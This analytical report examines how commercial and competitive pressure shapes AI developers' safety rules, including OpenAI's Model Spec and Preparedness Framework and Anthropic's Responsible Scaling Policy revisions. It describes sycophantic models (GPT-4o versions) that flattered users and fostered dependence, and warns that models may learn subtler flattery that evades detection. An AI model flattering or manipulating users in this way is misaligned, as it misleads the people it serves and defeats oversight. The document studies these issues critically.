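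Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. A company therefore cannot assume that more time with its chatbot is better for the user. The research does not show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may seek out a chatbot more often.

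The section probably survived the October 2026 rewrite. Mowshowitz found that most key root-level elements remained and named the rule on side effects as an exception. This evidence is indirect and does not show whether OpenAI kept the same wording.

#### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising makes time on site more valuable to the company. Each extra message from a subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee adds to the company's costs, so long conversations help it only if they make the subscriber more likely to keep paying. If the product carries ads, each extra message can also be a chance to show one.

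An ad next to an answer doesn't necessarily break the Model Spec. As OpenAI explained in March 2026, the document describes the model and not the entire product, so separate software could choose and display the ad. But if the model recommended a brand of running shoes because the manufacturer had paid OpenAI, it would be pursuing revenue for OpenAI, which the Model Spec forbids. OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, which rules out a hidden instruction to favor a sponsor.

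Neither promise clearly prevents ads from indirectly influencing which model OpenAI chooses. Suppose two candidate models give equally accurate answers, but one tends to end with a question that keeps the user talking. That model earns more from ads, and a product team could choose it for its better usage figures without discussing advertisers. OpenAI could check for this by testing whether its models became more likely to prolong conversations after it introduced ads.

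### Adult mode: objections that may have held

OpenAI's dispute over sexual content began before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, the AI companion app Replika used OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, thought this was risky, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its technology for adult content. Krueger later told the Times that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

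In October 2025, Altman announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, after writing that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". OpenAI said it would ask a newly formed council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being, but it announced the feature before it had the council's answer.

OpenAI's advisers unanimously opposed its plan for an "Adult Mode", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. One warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company's age check misidentified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so if that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million could have gained access.

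OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Like other coverage of the decision, the article relies on a Financial Times report.

OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to stop. Business Today (2026) describes the decision as part of a retreat from controversial experiments to core products. In the same week, OpenAI closed its video app Sora and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. Some of the objections came from investors, who could lose money if a scandal damaged the company. Their opposition shows that commercial pressure can also favor a stricter rule, particularly when the possible harm is easy to picture in a headline.

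The opponents of adult mode were in a stronger position than the testers who doubted HH, who had only an impression to weigh against favorable user data. The opponents had an error rate, a unanimous panel and several months to argue their case, and no known A/B test favored adult mode.

OpenAI has not permanently ruled out erotica for adults. According to Android Authority, it wants to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides. If that research found little harm, allowing the feature could be a justified revision rather than policy erosion.

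### What eight states allege about engagement

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly allege the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also allege that OpenAI rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing.

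On engagement, the states allege that OpenAI worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has responded that it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

Bernard and Hendrix note that the states behind the eight suits coordinated, share the same lawyers and use long identical passages. The suits should therefore not be counted as independent findings. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June.

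The public record on GPT-4o supports part of the engagement claim, since it shows that OpenAI rewarded user approval and released a flattering model because users liked it. It does not show that anyone wanted the model to flatter people or make them dependent, and the fact that OpenAI quickly withdrew HH is some evidence against that. OpenAI's decision to keep GG is more useful to the states, because by then the company knew that GG was too flattering. But OpenAI reportedly kept it for its skill in mathematics, science and coding, not its effect on usage.

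The states may not need to prove what OpenAI hoped to gain from flattery. Much of their main argument could succeed if they can show that the company's safety claims were false or unfounded. The suits could still produce evidence about motive, such as the Slack messages on HH or the name of the person who approved it. In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed OpenAI's approval process for the update among the open questions.

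### Has sycophancy fallen?

GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. That October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. It still failed to recognize harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated mental health crises, but it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

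Both comparisons concerned mental health, where flattery can do the most damage. They are less informative about everyday flattery, because a model can handle a crisis well and still praise a bad business plan.

OpenAI's own tests are wider in scope. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that newer models followed the Model Spec better than older ones, and concluded that the improvement was broad and real. It acknowledged that judging the older models against more recent rules slightly biased the comparison. Because OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests, the result would be more convincing if an outside group replicated it.

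OpenAI's evidence on users in distress is harder to interpret. After GPT-5's release, the company's safety team examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures describe users rather than the model's replies, so they cannot show whether flattery had declined. OpenAI also cannot compare them with figures from before the GPT-4o update to see whether such cases were becoming rarer, because it was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress that spring.

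People are also likely to notice crude flattery sooner than subtle flattery. Users caught HH within days because it called them geniuses. Experts cited by Georgetown Law warn that models may learn more skillful flattery that is harder to detect, such as raising a few minor objections to a plan before endorsing it. Users may well like that even more, so neither thumbs-up ratings nor return rates would reveal the problem.

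Some users disliked GPT-5 because it seemed colder, and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI responded by letting customers choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". A friendly tone does not have to change what the model says about a bad idea. OpenAI could test whether it does by giving every personality the same set of flawed plans and publishing how often each one points out the flaws.

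## Competition and commitments on catastrophic risk

Return rates put little direct pressure on a developer's rules about catastrophic risk, because few users notice how well a company guards a model against theft or against people who want to build a weapon. More of the pressure comes from rivals, who can win customers and staff during the months that a safeguard can delay a release. Two leading developers address this problem in their frontier safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment that it would pause regardless of what others did.

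### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new one. Under the framework, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and must halt development of a Critical one until it has specified which safeguards would be enough.

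The competitor clause is in a section on marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds to what already exists. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove that it has.

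Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential threats, told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The article quotes OpenAI as writing that it "may adjust our requirements". In the original source, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the next sentence lists conditions that make this clause much narrower than it appears in the quotation.

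Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, argue that the framework does not guarantee any risk mitigation practices. That reading is severe, because the framework says a model rated High "must" have safeguards. However, OpenAI's leadership decides whether those safeguards are sufficient and whether the company has met its commitments.

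Rivals can also affect a launch when OpenAI does not use the clause. When OpenAI's internal safety advisers assess whether safeguards are sufficient, they consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. The clause's conditions do not apply to this assessment. If the advisers accepted weaker safeguards because rival models were already dangerous, that could have much the same effect as using the clause.

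The new section added a permission to OpenAI's framework, though the company's change log describes it as an effort to "clarify our focus on marginal risk". The framework's first version, from 2023, contained no comparison with competitors, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit provisions of this kind at six of the thirteen organizations that had published a framework by October 2025. Some are only hinted at. Amazon, for instance, asks only whether a model helps people more than published research and existing tools do, and those tools may or may not include other companies' models. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that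 line in September but may still lower security for a model that is no more capable than less secure public ones.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

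Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out what the company would do if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready. Anthropic would use interim measures, such as blocking some answers. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model or, where the danger was theft, delete its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until it had the required security. Anthropic expected to rarely need the harshest steps.

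A footnote already weakened the commitment. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 version was much stricter. According to Williams and colleagues, it allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. A reviewer who compared each later version with the 2023 text would have seen the exception widen well before 2026.

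Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal or deletion; pause comparable training | No general duty to pause; delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
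| Model could greatly speed up AI research | At minimum, security against theft by state-level attackers | Similar security is a recommendation for the industry; Anthropic plans security research, detailed logging and other measures |
| Model could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | "ASL-3" safeguards required | Keep or improve the existing ASL-3 safeguards |
| Rivals have weaker safeguards | May lower its own, while pressing for regulation | May cite rivals' risk to justify going ahead, with analysis and board approval |
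| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when it releases a model | An assessment of overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The revision removed some duties and added others. In the new Risk Reports, Anthropic must state when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are equally risky. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes.

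The two remaining promises to delay apply to a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, and this delay will last until its own protection is as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, although Anthropic said it was preparing for that situation. In such a race, the policy requires explanations and approvals but no delay. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included the appendix on competitors.

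### Should a developer stop if its rivals will not?

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would "set the pace". It says careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could become less safe. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and had helped METR develop the original idea of such policies, has said the aim was never to get responsible companies to slow down alone.

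This argument relies on the claims that the danger depends on the whole industry, that rivals would continue regardless, and that a developer loses influence over what happens next if it stops.

#### The danger depends on the whole industry

The claim is most plausible for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get good help from one model, a second company's safeguards may protect few people. But Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to be met because models have different strengths.

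The claim is weaker for accidents, because a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users even if a rival's chatbot is equally bad.

It is weaker still for loss of control. Suppose six developers each run a 1% risk of losing control of a model, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.85%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.90%. Stopping therefore lowers the total risk by almost the full percentage point that the developer was running, even though the other five continue.

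The pause would backfire in this example only if it raised the risk at each of the other five developers from 1% to more than about 1.2%. That could happen if they had relied on the careful developer's safety research, or if its absence made them hurry. Nobody has measured this effect, so 1.2% is only a threshold, not an estimate. For Anthropic's argument to hold, its rivals must not only be careless but become more careless when Anthropic stops.

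#### Rivals would continue regardless

Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of the new policy that governments had acted slowly on AI safety and had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Both points make an industry-wide pause without government help look unlikely.

Anthropic's history is partly evidence against the claim. Within months after Anthropic published its first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later added bioweapons filters similar to Anthropic's. Rivals do sometimes copy a safeguard, though a company gives up much less by publishing a policy or adding a filter than by halting development.

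The claim that a lone pause would make the world less safe was also a forecast, since Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen". The footnote in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if it did arise, so the company could have kept the commitment until then. Karnofsky replies that a last-minute change would have looked worse and that the old policy was already distorting daily work.

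That is a fair reason to act early, but outsiders can check much less when a change is based on what rivals will probably do. If Anthropic had waited and then used the footnote, outsiders could have asked which developer had passed which threshold and which safeguards it lacked.

#### A developer that stops loses influence

How much influence a developer would lose depends on how long it pauses. A leading company might lose little in three weeks but could become irrelevant in three years. Karnofsky was thinking of very long pauses. The old policy required protection against theft by state-level attackers once models became capable enough. He saw no way to achieve this within about two years except by pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down to a similar degree. Anthropic also cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was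 "currently not possible".

The argument is strong against a promise to wait for a safeguard nobody knows how to build, but much weaker against a short pause for one the company knows how to build. Anthropic could have dropped only the open-ended duty to pause and kept a duty to pause for up to, say, three months when a known safeguard was late.

A developer can also gain influence from caution. Williams and colleagues mention that a company known for safety may find it easier to attract customers and talented staff, and may have more say in how governments write regulations. No one knows how these gains compare with the losses from a delay. Because influence is hard to measure, a company can cite it to defend almost any release. The argument would be better if the company stated in advance what it hoped to achieve with its influence and later reported whether it had. Anthropic partly does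 this with its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that it promises to grade itself on.

A pause might also influence governments by showing them that the danger was real. Karnofsky doubts it would do so while the evidence is ambiguous, and expects it would look like crying wolf. But he accepts that in some future situation, pausing alone as a warning could be the best option.

### Pressure to find that a model is safe

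Karnofsky also argues that the commitment to pause was undermining the assessments meant to trigger it. Under the policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down, which could have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but he did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

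This is unusually direct evidence of how a commercial stake can affect a safety judgment. As at Stafford Hospital, the written rule can stay the same while the people who apply it respond to pressure, in this case by becoming more reluctant to judge a model dangerous.

Ambiguous evidence makes such reluctance harder to detect. Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

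In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz relays another critic's reply that if Anthropic does not trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed, though gracefully, because the company noticed.

The two sides largely agree about the pressure but disagree about the remedy. If a company no longer has to stop when it finds a dangerous capability, it should find it easier to report one honestly, but the report also becomes less useful. Anthropic could instead have kept the requirement to stop and had someone who would lose nothing from an unwelcome result do the measuring. The outside reviewers in version 3.0 do not have that role, since they comment on a Risk Report but cannot block a release.

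### Do the two revisions count as policy erosion?

Both revisions reduced protection on paper, and neither company presented new evidence that the protection was unnecessary. Anthropic's evidence was about feasibility, namely that capabilities had turned out to be hard to measure and that one company could not build the strongest safeguards alone. That is a good reason to rewrite a promise the company expects to break, but it does not make the models less dangerous.

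It is harder to establish whether commercial pressure caused the changes. Both companies named competition as a reason, but they described it as a problem for the world's safety, not for their revenue. A company that cared only about revenue could have made the same change and given the same explanation. Karnofsky has said that his main motive was to correct design flaws, and he describes pressure on the assessments, not on the decision to rewrite the policy.

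Anthropic's revision is still closer to policy erosion than OpenAI's changes to its Model Spec on self-harm and side effects, because Anthropic itself named competition as a cause.

### How one weak rival can lower every standard

Competitor clauses could affect a whole industry. Suppose five developers protect their models at levels 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, where a higher number means stronger protection.

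| Developer | At first | All match the weakest | All stay one level above the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

If every developer may match the weakest, and does, the average falls from 3.6 to 2, although E has changed nothing. OpenAI's clause is better because it requires the company to stay more protective than its rival, as in the last column. But OpenAI did not specify by how much, and with a tiny margin the average would still fall to just above 2.

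Levels can fall this way more easily than they can rise. If E dropped to 1, the others could follow it down again, but OpenAI's clause would not require anyone to restore what they had removed if E later improved to 4. Anthropic's promise to delay until its protection matches its competitors' applies only if all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards, so one careless company can suspend it. However, if a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a release to do so.

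Williams and colleagues also warn of a slower process, in which companies each accept small increases in risk and nobody adds them up. Suppose five companies take turns loosening a safeguard, and each time the total risk rises by 5%, which the company judges not to be meaningful. After three rounds, the risk has more than doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). OpenAI's condition that a change must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk" would prevent this only if the company measured the increase from a fixed baseline, which the clause does not specify.

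Before using a competitor clause, a company has to judge how capable a rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. It may overestimate the capability, because companies sometimes exaggerate what their models can do, and underestimate the protection, because rivals keep some safeguards confidential. Both mistakes make loosening its own safeguards look more acceptable, and a company in a hurry has little reason to check for them.

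Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to an aviation company asking a regulator for weaker safety rules because a competitor has caused more deaths. The comparison is a little unfair to the developers, because one airline's crashes do not endanger another's passengers, whereas a weapon built with a rival's model could kill anyone, however careful everyone else is.

### A threshold that led to stronger safeguards

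In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make weapons, and its policy required it to act as if the model had. To comply, Anthropic built increasingly accurate filters for dangerous questions and answers, and it later reported that the costs had been reasonable. Karnofsky believes that the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy.

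This is good evidence that a written threshold can change what a company does, even in a competitive market and when the test results are uncertain. But the safeguard was affordable and did not require Anthropic to stop training, so the episode does not show that the company would have kept a much more expensive promise.

Anthropic had also narrowed the standard eight days before applying it. ASL-3 includes security against people who want to steal the model. Until version 2.2 took effect on May 14, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning those who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic disclosed the change and argued that few employees could steal a model, and that someone seeking help with a weapon was more likely to get around a public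 model's safeguards than to obtain a stolen copy.

Those reasons concern the actual risk and may well be right. The timing still makes a commercial cause plausible, because a company that fell short of the old standard would have had to fix the problem, find an equivalent measure or hold back the model. To find out, one would need to know when staff first proposed the exclusion and whether Anthropic could have met the old standard on May 22, the day it announced the safeguards.

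### Changes that developers did not announce

The competitor clause and the end of the commitment to pause were public, so critics could respond to them. Many smaller changes are much harder to notice. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counted such changes by comparing successive frameworks with the developers' explanations of what they had changed.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 framework texts from twelve developers, along with nine related documents and every change log, announcement or marked-up copy. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions of their framework. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment was any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, with wording that ranged from "must" to "may".

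A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequences, who had to act, or what the company would disclose. Replacing "will" with "may" counted, but rewording a commitment without changing its strength did not.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change counted as announced. It counted as partly announced if the account named the commitment or its general subject but not the direction or substance of the change, and as silent otherwise. Partly announced changes count as silent in Zhu's strict rate but not in the lenient rate.

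#### Anthropic's version 3.0

The move from version 2.2 to 3.0 involved 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not identify 27. This gives:

- Strict rate: (31 + 27) / 86 = 67%
- Lenient rate: 27 / 86 = 31%

Of the 69 commitments that Zhu traced from version 2.2, Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 and strengthened four. Nine stayed materially the same. Zhu also counted 26 new commitments.

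Anthropic announced the end of its commitment to pause and explained that change at length. The explanation did not mention that the company had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In version 2.2 of the policy, the list had one entry, the ability to greatly assist or automate sophisticated cyberattacks. Version 3.0's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, but its explanation did not connect those commitments to that document.

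Under version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to record any differences from the previous version in a change log. In the entry for 3.0, Anthropic calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement, but lists no differences. Anthropic publishes a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for version 2.2 and versions 3.1 to 3.3, but not for 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark almost every line and be hard to read, but Anthropic could still have listed the commitments it changed.

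#### Results for all developers

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account from the developer. xAI made the other four and published no account of any of them, so Zhu left it out of the rates. If all 88 of xAI's material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise from 64% to about 71%.

| Type of change | Number | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved | 187 | 70% | 33% |
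| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| Added | 151 | 62% | 27% |
| All | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Some changes are easy to miss even in the text. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates", which gives an evaluator no number to test against, but its announcement described the thresholds as sharper. OpenAI added a footnote under which a model derived from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. None of the twelve items in its change log mentioned the footnote.

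Zhu found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions weakened, removed or moved them. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If every addition counted as a tightening, the share would fall to about 48%. That calculation favors the developers too much, since a new duty to publish a report does not replace a duty to pause. But the 75% figure alone overstates how uniformly the frameworks were weakened. The latest revisions by Google DeepMind and Meta each strengthened more commitments than they weakened.

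#### Structural secrecy or decoupling?

Many changes were only partly announced, which fits Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy, in which specialized teams lose sight of the whole. People who write change logs tend to describe a revision by theme, such as making safeguards "less prescriptive", so readers can't see the individual commitments under each theme. But structural secrecy doesn't explain why companies would be quieter about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Zhu argues that decoupling fits this difference better, because an organization that keeps strict rules for show would rather talk about what it adds than about what it removes.

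The evidence for decoupling is weaker than it appears from the 70% and 52% rates. On the lenient reading, the rates are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers were therefore vaguer about weakened commitments, but there is little sign that they omitted these more often. They also failed to clearly announce 62% of their additions, which is odd if they wanted to advertise them.

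Decoupling would also leave the published rules strict, but the companies loosened theirs, and Anthropic openly defended its largest change. Zhu's comparison of documents cannot show whether practice also departed from the text. Overall, the results are consistent with people describing their own revisions imprecisely and emphasizing the parts they like, an explanation Zhu also allows for.

#### How reliable are the figures?

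Zhu designed the coding rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude models helped with the first coding and did all the repeat coding. Their agreement shows that different models apply Zhu's instructions similarly, but not that the instructions capture what a lawyer or a regulator would consider important. Anthropic also makes Claude, and two of the eight revisions used to calculate the rates were to Anthropic's policies.

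The boundary between announced and partly announced changes was particularly uncertain. Two other Claude models also classified changes as announced, partly announced or silent, and scored about 0.6 for agreement with Zhu's decisions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. But the effect on the totals was small, with the two models' strict rates in that sample at 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

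The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Each change counts equally, so dropping an item from a list has the same weight as ending the commitment to pause.

Zhu's data don't show why a company left a change unannounced. The writer may have overlooked it or thought it too small to mention, or the company may have hoped nobody would notice. If an earlier draft of Anthropic's announcement had mentioned the list of dangerous capabilities and someone had deleted that mention, that would be much stronger evidence of concealment than the omission alone.

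## Who may change a policy and how the change is reviewed

When an AI developer loosens a safety rule, outsiders can sometimes read the new wording, but they rarely learn who approved the change or what that person knew about the risk. Refineries and drug factories in the United States must establish both before making a change.

### Management of change at refineries

The federal safety standard that covered BP's Texas City refinery requires a written procedure, called management of change, for examining changes to a refinery's chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. According to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the procedure must address five things before any change: the technical basis, the effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who has to authorize it. The refinery must also train the affected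 workers before it restarts the equipment.

Only a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve identical to the old one, is exempt. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the standard, lists replacing a steel valve with a brass one as a subtle change that needs evaluation. OSHA suggests in nonbinding guidance that one authorized person with a checklist can review a minor, well-understood change, while a complex change may need a formal hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

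The guidance also warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes. It advises employers to set a time limit for each temporary change and monitor it, because such changes otherwise tend to become permanent.

A change can still need a review even if it doesn't alter equipment. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, a blog post by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes a 2009 OSHA memorandum that extended the management-of-change requirement to some staffing changes, reorganizations and budget revisions. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that halves the time for safety testing should have that change reviewed, even if the wording of its policy stays the same.

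Refineries must audit their compliance with the safety standard at least every three years. The standard was already in force at Texas City when staff there signed off on requirements they had not met, so a good written procedure is necessary but not enough.

### The quality unit in a drug factory

The refinery standard lets employers decide who authorizes a change, but the drug rules are stricter. eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978) requires every manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. The unit also approves or rejects any procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity.

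The 2012 edition of the regulations (govinfo, 2012) requires the appropriate department to draft a change to a specification and the quality control unit to review and approve it. A production department that wants a looser limit on an impurity may therefore draft the new limit but cannot approve it.

The factory must also hold each batch of ingredients until the quality control unit releases it, so nobody can skip the review by not asking for it.

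The quality control unit is still part of the company. According to the eCFR, a manufacturer of vaccines or other biological products must also get the regulator's approval before it distributes a product made with a change that has a substantial potential to reduce safety or effectiveness.

### A checklist for AI policies

These rules suggest that any change to an AI safety policy should require a written reason, a hazard assessment completed beforehand, a named approver, a record, and an expiry date if the change is temporary.

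Suppose a developer's rule requires the assistant to let a user end a conversation without offering a reason to stay. A product manager wants to allow one suggestion after the goodbye. The manager writes on the change form that many surveyed users asked for suggestions. Before launch, testers try the new rule in simulated late-night conversations with teenagers and people in distress, and count how often the user stays up. The head of user safety, whose bonus does not depend on how often users return, approves a 90-day trial. The form, the test results and the signature go into a file that later reviewers can read.

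After 90 days the old rule returns unless the manager applies again with evidence from the trial. Without the expiry date, someone who disliked the suggestions would have to argue for removing them, probably despite data showing that more users had come back.

Many changes to a model specification correct a typo or clarify an example, so a full review of every edit would be wasteful. A developer could copy OSHA's lighter procedure for minor changes. But someone then has to decide which changes are minor, and a person in a hurry will be tempted to classify a change from "should" to "may" as minor. A workable rule is that a change is minor only if it allows no answer that the old text forbade.

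### How OpenAI changes its Model Spec

In its March 2026 account, OpenAI wrote that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec and that "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final update. Dozens of people have contributed text and many more have commented, from departments including research, product, safety, policy and legal. OpenAI said it was pleasantly surprised by how often contributors reached consensus once they had written down the tradeoffs precisely.

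This is a good way to find mistakes. A lawyer may notice a problem that an engineer misses, and a low-ranking employee who sees harm can propose a fix. OpenAI also keeps a good record, because anyone can compare the dated versions.

It does less well on the other requirements. OpenAI named no person who can refuse a change, described no hazard assessment required before a change, and did not mention expiry dates. Some of these steps may exist inside the company, but an outsider cannot tell whether the safety staff can veto a change or only give one opinion among many. If product staff are among the approvers, people responsible for usage may be helping to approve the rules that limit it.

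OpenAI listed four things that drive most updates: public feedback, problems that staff find in development and testing, changes to its other policies, and new capabilities or products. Commercial metrics are not on the list, but they could influence an update indirectly, since a launch date can determine when the company needs a rule for a new product.

#### When the text follows the model

When a model's behavior conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI may change either the model or the text. If staff respond to a violation by rewriting the rule to permit what the model already does, drift in practice can become policy.

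The danger is greatest if the company chooses between retraining the model and rewriting the policy according to who complains. Suppose that in one year a model is stricter than the policy in ten places and looser in ten others. Users complain about the refusals, so the company retrains the model to fix those ten places. Few users complain about the loose answers, so the company loosens the policy to match the model in five of the other places and retrains the model in the remaining five. The model now matches the policy in all 20 places, but five rules are looser than before and none is stricter, although nobody set out to loosen the policy.

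A test of how well a model follows its specification would not reveal that the company had rewritten the rules to fit the model. Suppose the model fails 10 of 100 tests, and the company retrains it to pass four of those and rewrites the rules behind the other six. The model now scores 100% against the new text but 94% against the old one. OpenAI could publish both scores for each new model, using an early version of the Model Spec as the fixed baseline. Someone would then have to explain any difference between the scores, though there might be a good reason for it.

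In the same account, OpenAI compared the Model Spec to a constitution with case law, and wrote that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". Published rules do make changes visible, but to judge whether a change was justified, readers would also need to know whether the model was already breaking the old rule. The changelog should therefore record which edits began as a mismatch between the rule and the model's behavior.

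#### Two examples from Anthropic

In October 2024, Anthropic reported in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it had completed its most recent safety evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the extra days had produced better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed tests.

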